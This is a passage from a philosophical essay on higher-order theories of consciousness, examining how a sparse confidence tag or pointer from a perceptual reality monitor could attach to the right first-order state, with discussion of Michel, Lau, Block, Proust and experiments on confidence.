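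Gottlieb finds that few if any higher-order thought theorists accept the relational reading, and he lists Rosenthal, Brown and Jacob Berger among those who reject it. The people he lists as presenting the theory in relational terms, including Jonah Wilberg, Alex Byrne and Ned Block, are not higher-order thought theorists. The theorists have contributed to the confusion by sometimes introducing their theory with the relational version, which is easier to explain. Berger replied to Wilberg in a 2014 paper, *Consciousness is Not a Property of States*. He and Brown hold that, strictly speaking, it is the person who is conscious, and that a first-order state is conscious only in the sense that the person appears to be in it.

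The dispute grew out of an objection about misrepresentation, which Coleman credits Karen Neander with making influential. Suppose a person's visual system represents a circle, and her higher-order thought is that she is seeing a square. The higher-order thought seems to play no role if her experience is of a circle, and the visual state seems to play none if it is of a square. Rosenthal holds that her experience is of a square. Picciuto objects that the theory is meant to explain how the circle state becomes conscious, but it then implies that this state is conscious and that having it is like seeing a square.

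Block's version uses a higher-order thought whose target is missing. He takes the theory to claim that a suitable higher-order thought is sufficient for a conscious state, and that a state must be the object of such a thought to be conscious. Suppose a higher-order thought of seeing red occurs without any visual state. The first claim implies that a conscious state exists, and the second implies that this state is the object of a higher-order thought. But the visual state of red doesn't exist, and the higher-order thought is not the object of another thought, so no state can be the conscious one.

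Coleman, a critic of Rosenthal's theory, thinks this argument fails because Rosenthal does not hold the second claim in the form Block needs. On Rosenthal's view, an existing sensory state becomes conscious by being the object of a higher-order thought, but experience itself requires only the thought. Weisberg and Rosenthal say that the state the person seems to be in is merely an "intentional object", something a thought can be about whether or not it exists, like Macbeth's dagger. They also consider replying that without the visual state, the higher-order thought would lack the feedback it needs to form. They recognize that this might make such cases rarer without settling what the theory implies about them.

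In *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, Lau and Brown also describe Brown's reply. His theory places an experience's feel in the higher-order state, so it does not require a non-existent state to be conscious. They regard this reply and Rosenthal's as adequate, but concede that some readers find talk of a conscious state that does not exist downright unacceptable.

Lau and Brown point to a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome that might show that some experiences have no first-order representation as their target. Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex report vivid hallucinations of faces and objects, though they are otherwise cognitively intact and know that they are hallucinating. If first-order representations depend on the primary visual cortex, as Block was inclined to think, these experiences have no target. But much of the visual cortex survives in these patients and may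 still represent the faces, so the cases are clearer evidence that first-order representations don't depend on the primary visual cortex than that these patients lack them.

Weisberg and Rosenthal rely on change blindness, where people miss an obvious change in an object. For example, a person may be aware of seeing the object's old colour when tests show that her visual system has registered the new one. They take this as strong evidence that consciousness can misrepresent perception. But if a representation of the old colour lingers alongside the new one, the higher-order thought may instead be about the lingering state, and accurate.

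Coleman's main objection to the non-relational reading is that it cuts people off from their own perceptions. He imagines a rabbit pressed up into a sheet of blue velvet from below, so that a viewer sees a rabbit shape. If someone removes the rabbit and the stiff cloth keeps its shape, the view does not change, so the viewer was only ever seeing the sheet. Likewise, he argues, if a higher-order thought would produce the same experience without the visual state, the person was not conscious of the visual state even when it was there. Non-relational theorists can accept this, because they set out to explain how a person's mental life appears to her.

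It matters much less which state a higher-order thought is about in theories where the thought alone determines what the experience is like. In these theories, someone who thinks "I am seeing a red dot on the left" has the same experience whether the thought is about a perception, a memory or nothing.

### Why a sparse tag needs its target

A sparse tag's own content cannot settle what an experience is like. If that content were all that mattered, every experience with the value 0.75 would be the same, whether the person was looking at the dot, looking at the line or smelling coffee. Gottlieb argues that an ordinary visual experience is so detailed that a higher-order state could produce it alone only if the state's content were rich and fine-grained. He doubts that even a thought in the form of a sentence could do this for a busy scene like Times Square at night, and proposes a map-like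 format with pictorial parts instead. A single number has far less content than a thought in the form of a sentence.

Lau and Brown describe the joint determination view, which suits sparse states better and which Fleming's proposal resembles. On this view, the higher-order state amounts to something like "I am vividly perceiving the content of first-order representation F". It sets how vivid the experience is, and F supplies the colour and shape, so what the person experiences depends on which representation F is. Suppose the dot and the line are both represented and the value is 0.75. The person has a fairly vivid experience of a red dot if F is the dot's representation, and of a tilted line if F is the line's, even though the value and the two visual representations are the same in both cases.

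If F is missing, Lau and Brown expect an experience with little specific content. People would be confident that they had seen a colour but unable to name it, because the experience contained no particular colour. Lau and Brown suspect that peripheral vision is often like this. A confidence value for mere presence, such as the one in Fleming's model, could perhaps do without a target, since it may only have to explain a sense that something is there.

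They acknowledge a weakness in joint determination. A higher-order thought that includes the concept of pain helps explain why a state seems painful, but it is much less clear why merely referring to a first-order state should affect experience. They do not argue strongly for the view, and think it depends on whether prefrontal activity is too coarse to represent the detail of experience by itself. Weisberg and Rosenthal cannot say what evidence would show whether the marker in Lau's theory is only a neural pointer or has representational content. If it had rich content, Lau could also give the non-relational reply, but his theory would no longer be sparse.

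Joint determination avoids one kind of error, because a tag with no colour in its content cannot represent a green state as red. But the tag can still attach to the wrong state. Suppose the monitor computes 0.95 from the current perception of a red dot, and the value attaches to the memory of a blue dot. On this view, the person would vividly see a blue dot that is not there, even though the tag has not misrepresented anything.

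## Pointers that join an address to a reliability label

A confidence value is less likely to be attached to the wrong state if the monitor sends it with the address of the state it assessed. Michel proposes this format for the monitor's output in PRM. He borrows it from computer programming, where a pointer is a symbol that gives the location of some information instead of the information itself. If a computer stores today's date at location 100, a program can use a pointer to 100 to find and fetch the date, which programmers call dereferencing.

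### From a signal to a belief

Suppose that activity with the address 101 in the visual system represents a red dot. If it is strong enough and lasts long enough, it reaches the monitor, which must determine its source. The source may be an object in the world, noise in the brain, or a memory or expectation that activates visual areas top-down. One cue is how far the activity rises above noise. Michel also mentions the effect of a person's intentions. A signal that changes with them probably comes from inside the brain, although people also control much of what they see by moving their eyes. Predictability is another cue, though slightly paradoxically, signals that arise involuntarily inside the brain are usually less predictable than signals from outside.

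The monitor then outputs the address with a label. In Michel's examples, the output means either that the signal at 101 matches the present state of the world or that it comes from inside the brain. A general system for forming beliefs receives this output and accesses the representation of a red dot at 101. The person is strongly disposed to believe that they are seeing a red dot, and the disposition persists even if someone tells them there is no dot. If the monitor outputs no pointer to 101, the visual system still represents the dot, but the person doesn't consciously see it.

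Block's *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* includes a diagram of the theory with three possible verdicts. "This is real" leads to conscious perception, "This is self-generated" to conscious imagery, and "This is noise" to no experience at all. On this reading, the label determines both whether a state becomes conscious and whether the person seems to be seeing the dot or imagining it. Michel describes the label as information about how reliably the signal represents the world, which suggests a degree, but his examples are verdicts. His description and examples are compatible if the monitor compares a degree of reliability with a criterion.

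The output is sparse, since it would have the same form if address 101 held a face or the sound of a trumpet. It is still more than a bare number, because one part identifies a target and the other gives a degree of confidence. With eight active states and a hundred levels of confidence, the two parts together take the 9.6 bits calculated earlier, however detailed the content at address 101 is.

In a computer, the address "101" refers to a particular location because the machine's circuits lead there whenever a program uses it. Neurons aren't numbered, so a neural address would have to be a pattern of activity, or a set of connections, that leads to particular neurons. Visual cortex suits this fairly well, because a simple stimulus excites only a small share of its neurons, and which ones are active reveals much about the stimulus. Such a pointer refers to the dot's representation because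 following it leads there, and it doesn't need to describe the dot or contain its representation.

Lau's own wording allows a simpler mechanism that needs no address. Closer To Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory* quotes him as calling the higher-order representation a "tag or label" that also works as a gate, routing sensory information onward for further processing. If every signal had its own gate, opening the dot's gate would let only the dot's signal through. But a system that received only the label could not tell which signal it was about, because that would depend on which gate had opened. In Michel's version, the output includes the address, so any system that receives the output can find the signal.

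### The dot and the line with two addresses

Let the dot's representation have the address 101 and the line's 102. The monitor assesses each separately and outputs two pairs.

| Reliabilities | Output with addresses | Mean | Above a criterion of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot 0.95, line 0.55 | (101, 0.95), (102, 0.55) | 0.75 | Dot |
| Dot 0.55, line 0.95 | (101, 0.55), (102, 0.95) | 0.75 | Line |
| Dot 0.75, line 0.75 | (101, 0.75), (102, 0.75) | 0.75 | Both |

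The mean is the same in all three cases, but the pairs differ, so the belief system can use them to select which representation to believe. The order in which the pairs arrive doesn't matter. A third, faint item at address 103 with a reliability of 0.40 would add a pair but leave the dot's pair unchanged, so it would not make the dot drop out of consciousness. This also works for two identical red dots, provided that their representations have different addresses.

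This all depends on the monitor assessing the signals separately. If it averaged the reliabilities first and then added an address, it might output (101, 0.75), which has a definite target but the wrong value. The monitor therefore has to track which address each piece of evidence came from, so the causal route matters here too. If someone swaps the wires, so that the line's signal arrives where the monitor expects the dot's, the monitor outputs (101, 0.55) and (102, 0.95), which also have definite targets but the wrong values.

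A pointer can also outlast its target. If the activity at 101 fades after the monitor has tagged it, the belief system reads only background noise there. The result might resemble the vague experience that Lau and Brown expect when the first-order state is missing.

Motion-induced blindness is some evidence that the monitor gives separate verdicts on things in view at the same time. In a standard display, a bright yellow disc stays still in front of a rotating grid of blue crosses, and after a while the viewer stops seeing the disc. Michel discusses the hypothesis that the disc behaves like a blind spot in the eye, which stays still while the rest of the scene moves. Michel suggests that the monitor therefore discards the disc's signal, even though the signal is strong. A single verdict on the whole scene could not remove the disc and keep the grid. But the effect doesn't show that the verdicts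 contain addresses, since separate gates would explain it just as well.

Most of the other evidence Michel gives for PRM concerns errors in the label. When neurons in visual areas are more excitable than usual just before a stimulus, people report more stimuli that aren't there and are more confident in their answers, even when their accuracy is the same. In another experiment, injecting noise into the visual cortex lowered people's accuracy but raised their confidence. Michel proposes that the monitor uses a fixed estimate of noise and so wrongly labels some of the extra activity as a reliable signal. These findings support the idea of a fallible monitor, but none shows a correct label attached to the wrong state, which is the kind of error that would be evidence about addresses.

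### What an address covers

Michel does not specify how much one address holds. In his example, one address holds the representation that there is a red dot, but he defines conscious perception in terms of consciously representing "a feature", which might be redness alone.

If each feature has its own address, the monitor has to tag redness and roundness separately. It can then mark the colour as clear and the shape as uncertain, which seems an advantage. But the tags would not show that the redness and roundness belong to one object, so the system would still have to solve the binding problem some other way. If each object has one address, the system must group the features before the monitor labels them, and a single label has to cover both a clear colour and a blurred outline.

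If addresses specified only locations, a perception, a memory and an expectation of a red dot on the left would all have the same address, and the monitor could not give them different labels. Finer addresses help only if perceptions and memories involve at least partly different neurons. Michel notes that this may be so, since memories held in sensory areas may have a different format from perceptions. He also cites recordings in which the visual cortex represented seen and remembered contents similarly, while rhythms in the lateral prefrontal cortex differed between them. These recordings give some support to the idea of a prefrontal monitor, but they suggest that an address in visual cortex may not always be enough to separate what someone sees from what they remember.

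Studies of visual working memory, which keeps a few items available for a short time, offer some support for addresses at the level of objects. *Visual working memory's pointer system* (Balaban and Luria, 2025) describes pointers that map representations in memory one-to-one onto objects in the environment. *Working memory needs pointers* (Awh and Vogel, 2025) argues that memory must recognise specific instances, or tokens, and bind them to their context. It proposes that pointers to places and times do this. Two identical dots are two tokens, so a pointer of this kind could refer to just one of them.

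### Changed contents and shared addresses

The pointer to today's date still works after midnight, when the computer has replaced the old date with a new one. This is useful for dates but risky for reliability labels, because the label may no longer fit the new content. Suppose the monitor outputs (101, 0.95) for a clear red dot, and a moment later the activity at 101 changes to a weak signal for green. A system that follows the pointer will then treat the green signal as highly reliable, although the monitor has never assessed it. Michel's label concerns the world "right now", so the monitor would have to keep renewing it. A programmer might store a version number with both the content and the pointer and ignore the label when the two numbers differ, and a brain would need some equivalent.

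Pointers in working memory have the opposite task, because they are useful when they survive a change in the object and let memory update the right representation. If the link between object and representation breaks, the memory resets. Balaban and Luria review experiments that use neural and behavioural signs of resetting to find out what a pointer needs to keep working. A monitor of perception could use pointers that follow an object through changes, but it should check a reliability label before keeping it for the changed object.

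Two signals can also share an address. Michel imagines that his robot's red and blue sensors sit next to each other and produce very similar signals. If the signals are similar enough, the monitor outputs pointers to the same address for both red and blue surfaces. The robot then forms the same belief in both cases, and might report that it knows people call the surfaces red and blue but that they are "just the same to me".

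Michel does not regard this as a fault. He combines PRM with quality space theory, which holds that red and green look different to someone because that person can tell them apart, rather than the reverse. Since the robot can't tell red from blue, they should look the same to it, and he thinks this helps give the robot its own point of view.

The example still leaves a problem about what a tag targets, because the robot's addresses depend on what the signals are like. In a computer, two separate locations can hold identical contents. But if similar signals always shared an address, two identical red dots would share one too, and they would get a single label even if the left dot were clear and the right one doubtful. Michel describes red and blue surfaces without saying that the robot sees them side by side, so he may not intend this. The obvious fix is to let an address depend on position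 as well as quality. The robot could then tag the two dots separately while still finding red and blue alike.

### How many pointers at once

Block notes that people can process only about four letters, digits or other easily distinguished symbols at once, while perception seems to represent many more items. If the monitor's pointers had the same limit, a person looking at a busy street would consciously see about four things at a time. Some theorists would welcome that result, since they think people see much less than they suppose. One pointer could also refer to a group, such as a grove of trees, but the whole group would then share a label, and a doubtful tree could pass the criterion because it was grouped with a clear one.

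Several recent proposals connect working memory's limit to pointers. Awh and Vogel suggest that pointers produce the brain signals that track how many items a person is holding in mind, whatever the items are. Chang, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Content-independent pointers mediate working memory storage for both visual and verbal stimuli*, note that one such signal, known from work on visual memory, appears in similar form when people hold different numbers of letters and words in mind. The preprint *Contextual Pointers and Sensory Codes in Working Memory* distinguishes a system that holds a limited number of pointers from one that stores sensory detail with limited precision.

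This is the best current reason to think that the brain uses something like content-free pointers. But these pointers track which item is which, and the proposals don't give them reliability labels. The monitor may also need its own pointers, because one of its jobs is to distinguish what a person is holding in memory from what they are seeing. If it has its own, the limit of about four may not apply to it.

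### A network that learns to use pointers

The evidence Michel cites for pointers in the prefrontal cortex is a computer model. Kriete, Noelle and colleagues (2013), in *Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia*, simulated small patches of prefrontal cortex, called stripes, that can each hold some information. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as gates that control when a stripe takes in, keeps, or sends out information.

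Their network processed three-word sentences such as "Bob ate steak". When it received "ate", it stored the word in one stripe and that stripe's location in another, which was reserved for the verb. To answer a question about the verb, the network used the stored location to open the right gate and output the word. Each of the ten words in the vocabulary could fill any of the three roles, which gives 1,000 possible sentences. In the standard test, the network trained on 200 of them.

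Kriete and colleagues compared this network with three others on unfamiliar sentences. A standard recurrent network, which carries information forward from word to word without separate stripes, did poorly on every test. A version that stored words directly in the stripes handled new combinations of familiar words and roles, but failed when a sentence paired words that had never appeared together in training. Adding gates on the output solved that problem. Only the network that stored locations also succeeded when a word appeared in a role it had never filled before, because the verb stripe had to learn only which location to read, not every word that might be there.

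A monitor with this ability could tag a face it had never come across, as long as the face's representation was at a familiar address. That would be an advantage over a monitor that had to learn a separate tag for each content.

The simulation shows that a network with a layout roughly like that of the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia can learn to use pointers, but it involved no recordings, so it doesn't show that brains do. The researchers built in the map of possible locations and supplied each word's role, and the network could point only to locations it had already used. In PRM, the monitor's pointers would have to reach the visual areas, but the simulated pointers led from one part of the prefrontal cortex to another. The network also stored no degree of reliability, so it models only the address, not the label. Michel calls this "preliminary evidence", which seems about right.

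### Block's case against pointers in the prefrontal cortex

Block thinks conscious perception depends on sensory areas, not the prefrontal cortex, but he considers pointers an improvement on older higher-order theories. If a thought repeated the content of a perception, the two should sometimes conflict, but he knows of no convincing case. He also notes that nobody can experience a surface as both pure red and pure green all over just by thinking that they do, since the experience requires equipment that holds an image still on the retina. A pointer avoids both problems because it has no colour content of its own.

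Pointers also change what brain recordings could show. Many researchers test prefrontal theories by trying to decode what a person sees from recordings of prefrontal activity. In one large study, this worked for categories such as faces and letters but not for the direction a face was turned. On Michel's view, such failures don't count against prefrontal theories, because the recordings should show whether someone is conscious of a stimulus but not necessarily what the stimulus is.

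Successful decoding is harder to interpret. Dehaene (2026), who defends the theory that a perception becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, expects every conscious content to have a corresponding group of prefrontal cells. He reports in his lecture slides that researchers could decode any of 10 to 15 pictures from such cells, even when a new picture appeared every tenth of a second. Block replies that the earliest of these signals, about 60 milliseconds after a picture appears, are probably unconscious, and that decoding in general may pick up thoughts about the pictures. He adds that the prefrontal cortex might represent a general content such as "red" and point to visual areas for the exact shade.

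Pointers are difficult to test because different pictures may activate different neurons in visual areas and so have different addresses. A decoder could then tell the pictures apart from the addresses alone, so successful decoding would not show whether the prefrontal cortex holds a copy or a pointer. Block lists how to find the pointers as an open question.

Block has two objections to the pointer theory itself. The first concerns experiments in which people look at pictures or videos that are normal where they fixate but lack colour or normal form elsewhere. People often fail to notice. Older higher-order theories can explain this by positing a prefrontal representation of a normal, coloured surround. Pointers have no perceptual content, so they can't supply the missing colour. Block suggests a possible reply, that people may see the strange surround but fail to apply the concepts they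 would need to notice it. The reliability label might also help, since Michel thinks the monitor underestimates the noise in peripheral vision. This could explain why a grey surround seems clear, but not why anyone would take it to be coloured.

The second objection is more serious because it concerns what should happen when a pointer breaks. Block and his colleagues surveyed studies in which doctors electrically stimulated patients' brains from inside the skull. With a few exceptions, such as effects on smell, stimulating the prefrontal cortex didn't reproducibly disturb what patients were perceiving, such as the doctor's face. To the patients, it was like a sham trial, in which they heard the sound of the stimulation but received no current. Block argues that if consciousness depended on prefrontal pointers, the current should sometimes degrade a pointer or redirect it to a different representation.

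Other researchers reply that prefrontal representations are spread over many neurons, so a local current may have little effect. Block accepts that this could explain why stimulation produces no coherent new image, but he thinks it doesn't explain why ongoing perception stays intact. His objection seems fair for pointers, because damaging an address should affect perception even if the damaged address doesn't point to anything in particular. However, these are null results, as he acknowledges, and the stimulation might have affected patients' ability to report a change.

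Michel responds that progress will require combining stimulation with behavioural tasks. A suitable task would be to have patients rate how clearly they see the dot and the line while the current is on. Redirecting a pointer should make one item clearer and the other less clear, whereas a general disturbance of the monitor should change both ratings in the same direction.

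## Attaching a value to a state by attention and timing

A monitor that sends an address with every confidence value needs addresses that the rest of the brain can follow. It could do without them if it dealt with one state at a time. Each value would then give only a degree of confidence, and its target would depend on where the observer's attention was when the value appeared. For example, a value of 0.95 is about the dot if it appears while the observer attends to the dot, and the next value, 0.55, is about the line if attention has moved there.

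A brain might use the order of processing to apply each confidence value to the state that passed through the monitor a moment earlier. Similarly, a supermarket checkout display shows only a number, and the shopper takes it to be the price of whatever the cashier has just scanned.

On this view, the representations of the dot and the line can both be active, but the monitor never assesses them together, so it never has to combine two reliabilities into one number. The state of attention or the order of events carries the three bits needed to pick out one of eight active states. The belief system can use that information without a label as long as the same selection governs what it receives. If attention sends the dot's content to the belief system while the monitor assesses the dot, the content and the value are paired by arriving at the same time.

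Attention and timing can link a confidence value to the right state only if attention selects one state at a time and the belief system uses each value before the next arrives. Similarly, a shopper gets the wrong price if two items cross the scanner at once or the display lags one item behind. Attention to a place may select a memory or an expectation along with the perception.

### Proust on metacognitive feelings

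The philosopher Joëlle Proust's account of metacognition also needs no labels. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she distinguishes two senses of "meta". In the first, metacognition is about a thought, so a person has to represent her own belief as a belief. In the second, "meta" refers only to the relation between a controller and the activity it controls. The controller can predict whether the activity will succeed without representing what the activity is about. Proust thinks that much human self-evaluation works this way, and that other animals have only this kind of metacognition. Rhesus monkeys can decline a perceptual trial that is too hard for them, in a pattern much like that of human volunteers, although nothing suggests that they have a concept of perception.

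In *How does metacognition work?* (2016), the cues for these predictions include when the neural activity for a task begins, how intense it is and how coherent it becomes. Lasting incoherence predicts failure. The brain can use these cues without inspecting the content of a thought. In rats, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex tracks how likely the animal is to sort a smell correctly, and some groups of neurons fire most when performance will be near chance.

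Suppose someone is trying to remember a name and feels uncertain. The feeling is about this attempt at remembering because this attempt is currently producing it. One could call this link causal contiguity. It is a version of the causal account of reference already discussed, in which the cause is whatever the person is currently doing. Proust stresses that a person has to engage in a task to get the feeling at all, which would be puzzling if the feeling were a judgment she could make about anybody's chances.

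*What kind of information do feelings express?* lists the parts of a feeling in Proust's theory. The central part is an affordance, an opportunity that the person senses as good or bad. The others are a place, a time ("now" or "soon"), a pleasant or unpleasant quality, an intensity from 0 to 1, and a degree of motivation to act in some way. Metacognitive feelings usually lack the place. An observer's doubt about the faint line might be unpleasant, with an intensity of 0.8, a time of "now" and an urge to look again, but none of these parts represents the line.

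Proust denies that the feeling refers to anything, which is more than the one-at-a-time reply requires. She thinks the feeling "resonates" to an opportunity and cannot strictly misrepresent, because misrepresenting requires attributing a property to an individual object. A person with the right concepts can redescribe the feeling afterwards and admit a mistake, such as having been afraid of a piece of wood that looked like a snake. This seems right for the role Proust gives the feeling, since someone doing only one thing can follow an urge to carry on or give up without representing what the urge is about. It is less helpful to a theory on which the tag settles whether the dot or the line becomes conscious, because that tag has to be about one of them.

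A feeling can have a specific target without describing anything. Arango-Muñoz (2014) discusses feelings that only one particular object would relieve, even though the person is unaware of that object. When a name is on the tip of the tongue, for instance, the wrong names leave the feeling in place and the right one ends it. What the feeling does and what stops it therefore identify a target that its content doesn't specify.

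### A broadcast signal with a local effect

Theories of learning in the brain contain a well-studied mechanism by which one number affects some connections much more than others. In ordinary Hebbian learning, the change in the connection between two neurons depends on the activity of the sending neuron and the state of the receiving one. A three-factor rule adds a modulator, often a chemical such as dopamine, that many connections receive at once. *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* gives the general form as

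ẇ = F(M, pre, post)

where ẇ is how fast the connection changes, *M* is the shared modulator, and "pre" and "post" are the local factors on either side of the connection. As Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, describe it, joint activity of the two neurons sets a flag at the connection, called an eligibility trace. The connection changes only if the modulator arrives while the flag is up. Neurons fire within milliseconds, whereas actions and their results take seconds, and the trace bridges the gap. Huertas, Schwettmann and Shouval (2016), in *The Role of Multiple Neuromodulators in Reinforcement Learning*, call the difficulty it addresses temporal credit assignment, the problem of relating a stimulus to a reward that comes later.

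The simplest version multiplies three numbers:

change in a connection = rate × global signal × local trace

Suppose the rate is 1, the global signal is 0.5, and the observer has just looked at the dot. As a result, connections carrying the dot's signal have a trace of 0.8, while those carrying the line's signal have a trace of 0.1.

| Connections for | Rate | Global signal | Local trace | Change |
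|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Line | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Every connection receives the same signal, 0.5, with nothing to indicate which ones it applies to. The dot's connections change eight times as much as the line's because the traces of the two groups already differ when the signal arrives.

Confidence could be the global signal. *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback* reports a study of people who improved at a perceptual task without being told whether their answers were right. The model that fitted their learning used the difference between their current confidence and the confidence they had come to expect. If the monitor outputs 0.75 on a task so hard that the person expects 0.25, the difference is 0.5, which is the signal in the table. Brain scans showed confidence signals resembling reward signals.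 These scans can't detect traces at single connections, so the link between confidence and the three-factor rule is a plausible guess.

Parts of the rule may also need changing. *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* models cells in the hippocampus that respond to an animal's location. Their learning does not fit three-factor rules that require the sending and receiving neurons to be active together, and the model uses traces that depend only on the sending neuron. It keeps the combination that matters here, a local trace and a signal that arrives later.

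### Whether a specific effect makes a signal about something

The 0.5 mostly changes the dot's connections, and the rest of the system acts as though the signal were about the dot. But the effect is a matter of degree, and the line's connections receive about a ninth of the total change. With traces of 0.8 and 0.7, the split would be nearly even, and it would be hard to say whether the signal was about the dot, both objects or neither.

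Mistakes are a worse problem for the view that a signal is about whatever it changes. Suppose the monitor assesses the line, but its signal arrives when the line's trace has faded to 0.1 and the observer has moved on to the dot. The dot's connections then change by 0.40 because of a judgment about the line. If that view were right, the signal would be about the dot and there would be no error. Calling it an error means taking the signal to be about the line, whose representation produced it, even though it changed the dot's connections.

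Something like this seems to happen in people. *The value of confidence* cites findings that a sense of accomplishment in one task can improve perception of an unrelated stimulus, even one the person is not aware of. If the sense of accomplishment is about anything, it is about the task. It changes sensitivity to the other stimulus because that stimulus was present at the same time.

Learning still works despite such accidents because they cancel out over many trials. For example, five trials might have a signal of +0.5 and another five a signal of −0.5. The line is always faintly active, with a trace of 0.1, so its connections gain 0.05 five times and lose 0.05 five times, for no net change. If the dot is active only on the +0.5 trials, its connections gain 0.4 five times, for a total of 2.0. A theory of consciousness can't rely on averages, because if the tag reaches the wrong state on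 one trial, the person consciously sees the wrong thing on that trial.

### Feelings that people attach to the wrong thing

The best-known errors of this kind involve fluency, the sense that something is easy to process. *Are metacognitive feelings sensitive to beliefs and inferences?*, also part of Proust's account, describes an experiment by Larry Jacoby and his colleagues in which people read a list of names while their attention was divided. Later they were more likely to judge some of those names famous, because having read the names before made them easy to process, and people took this ease as a sign of fame. People are also more inclined to believe a statement when it is easy to read.

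Some psychologists conclude that fluency is a generic feeling that people interpret using their goals and the situation. In their view, people hold a naïve theory that a feeling is about whatever they are doing at the time. Attaching a feeling to a state by timing is then a rule of thumb, and it fails whenever the feeling comes from something other than the current task. Proust objects that monkeys and young children use fluency without having any theory of their own minds. She thinks the feeling of familiarity and the feeling of knowing differ from the start, because each arises in a different activity and prompts a different action.

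Nussinson and Koriat (2008) showed people some anagrams with their solutions and some without, and asked them to rate how hard each would be for someone who had not seen the solution. People rated the solved ones as easier. When told that knowing the solution had biased them, they corrected their ratings, but the bias returned when they had to say under time pressure which of two anagrams other people would find harder. Knowing where the feeling of ease came from changed what people concluded from it, but apparently not the feeling itself. Either way, people attributed to the anagram an ease that came from having seen its solution.

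### Confidence that carries over

One might hope that confidence in a specific answer is less vague than a feeling of fluency. In *Confidence Leak in Perceptual Decision Making*, Rahnev, Koizumi and colleagues (2015) showed people 40 characters for one second, a mix of Xs and Os in red and blue, with colour independent of letter. People said whether there were more Xs or Os and rated their confidence from 1 to 4, then did the same for red and blue. If each rating depended only on the evidence for its own question, the two ratings should have been largely unrelated.

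Confidence about the letters and confidence about the colours were correlated in 25 of 26 people, with an average correlation of 0.23. A one-point rise in confidence about the letters went with a rise of 0.22 in confidence about the colours, after allowing for accuracy, speed and difficulty. People were not reliably more accurate about the colours after a right answer about the letters, so a spell of good attention can't easily explain the result. They were also more confident about the letters in blocks where the colour question was easy, although their accuracy about the letters was the same.

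A second experiment ruled out the explanation that people were habitually pressing the same key. People rated their confidence in one answer by moving a mouse along a line, and showed their confidence in the other by choosing whether to answer or to take a smaller, certain reward. The correlation between the two measures was 0.26, and was positive for 17 of 18 people.

Rahnev and colleagues explain the carry-over as a reasonable inference. Viewing conditions usually change slowly, so high confidence a moment ago suggests that the evidence is still good, and people lower their thresholds for being confident. In their model, the expected quality of the evidence is multiplied by e^(θ × ΔC), where ΔC is how far the previous rating was above the person's average and θ is how much the person adjusts. If θ is 0.2, the average rating is 2.5 and the previous rating was 4, the factor is e^0.3, or about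 1.35. A threshold of 1.5 for the top rating then falls to 1.11, so evidence of strength 1.2 now gets the top rating.

This is evidence that the ratings are contaminated more than that they have the wrong target. Each rating is still about its own judgment, and the person knows which one. But the one-at-a-time reply requires a value that arrives during the colour judgment to depend on the colours, and part of it depends on the letters. If a criterion for conscious perception shifted in the same way, an observer could become conscious of a faint line because they had just been sure of a dot. The experiment tested explicit ratings, so it is unclear whether an unconscious monitor behaves this way.

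### Two letters in one moment of attention

Recht, Mamassian and de Gardelle (2019), in *Temporal attention causes systematic biases in visual confidence*, tested what happens when attention doesn't separate two items. They showed the 26 letters of the alphabet at the same spot, one every 83 milliseconds, and marked two of them with white rings. People then typed the two letters in order and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 3. The analysis covered 32 people, who did 500 trials each.

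People often miss a second target that comes 150 to 300 milliseconds after the first, an effect called the attentional blink. They usually catch one that follows immediately, and a common explanation is that both targets fall within one episode of attention. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern in accuracy. Participants were as accurate on an immediately following letter as on one six or nine places later, and much less accurate on letters two or three places later. But their confidence in the immediately following letter was as low as during the blink, about 0.63 of a point below what accuracy predicted, and every participant showed this gap. Another 29 people, who rated only one of the letters on each trial, showed it too, so the burden of giving two ratings does not explain it.

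A theory that ties one value to one episode of attention has trouble here because the episode contains two letters and the second gets a value that doesn't suit it. People were still more confident when they had the second letter right than when they had it wrong, so the value was not simply a rating of the whole episode. Recht and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed that they could have reversed the order of the two letters. A low rating would then be partly about the order, and would be justified even if the person had seen both letters well. Low confidence alone can't show what the rating was about, because researchers now have many ways of changing confidence while accuracy stays the same, as Rahnev notes in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*.

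Their other finding fits the one-at-a-time reply better. After the blink, attention ran late, and people tended to report a letter that came after the marked one. They were also more confident in these late errors than in early ones. Recht and colleagues propose that the ring triggers a boost spread over several letters, and that the letter with the most accumulated evidence supplies both the answer and the confidence. The confidence value would then be about the letter that attention selected, and the person's mistake would be taking that letter for the one in the ring.

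### Confident reports of a neighbouring letter

Similar errors occur across space. Graziano and Sigman (2009), in *The Spatial and Temporal Construction of Confidence in the Visual Scene*, showed participants a ring of twelve letters for about a tenth of a second. Up to a second later, a small red circle appeared beside one position, and participants typed the letter that had been there and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 per cent. Only two people took part, but each did 5,184 trials.

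When the two participants were wrong, they usually named another letter from the ring. One did so in 77 per cent of errors and the other in 92 per cent, compared with 44 per cent expected by chance. Their most confident errors mostly named a letter right next to the marked position. When they had picked a nearby letter, Graziano and Sigman told them so and asked which side of the marked position it had been on. They answered at chance, with 49 and 43 per cent correct. Yet they knew exactly where the red circle was, and in a separate test they could locate a single dot shown with the letters more than 95 per cent of the time.

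One interpretation is that confidence produced by the letter at one position became attached to the neighbouring letter. Graziano and Sigman favour another, that people identified the neighbouring letter correctly but put it in the wrong place. The confidence would then be about the right representation, that of the letter, and the error would lie in binding the letter to a position. In a further experiment, people rated their confidence in the letter and in its position separately. On error trials, they tended to be sure of the letter and unsure of the position. The single rating had covered both, with no indication of which it mainly reflected. This makes it hard to count confident errors as cases of confidence attached to the wrong state, though they do show that attending to a position doesn't guarantee that only the letter there is selected.

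### Several things seen at once

Most people would say they see the dot and the line together. If the monitor assesses one at a time, only one should be conscious at any moment, and we need to explain why people report seeing both.

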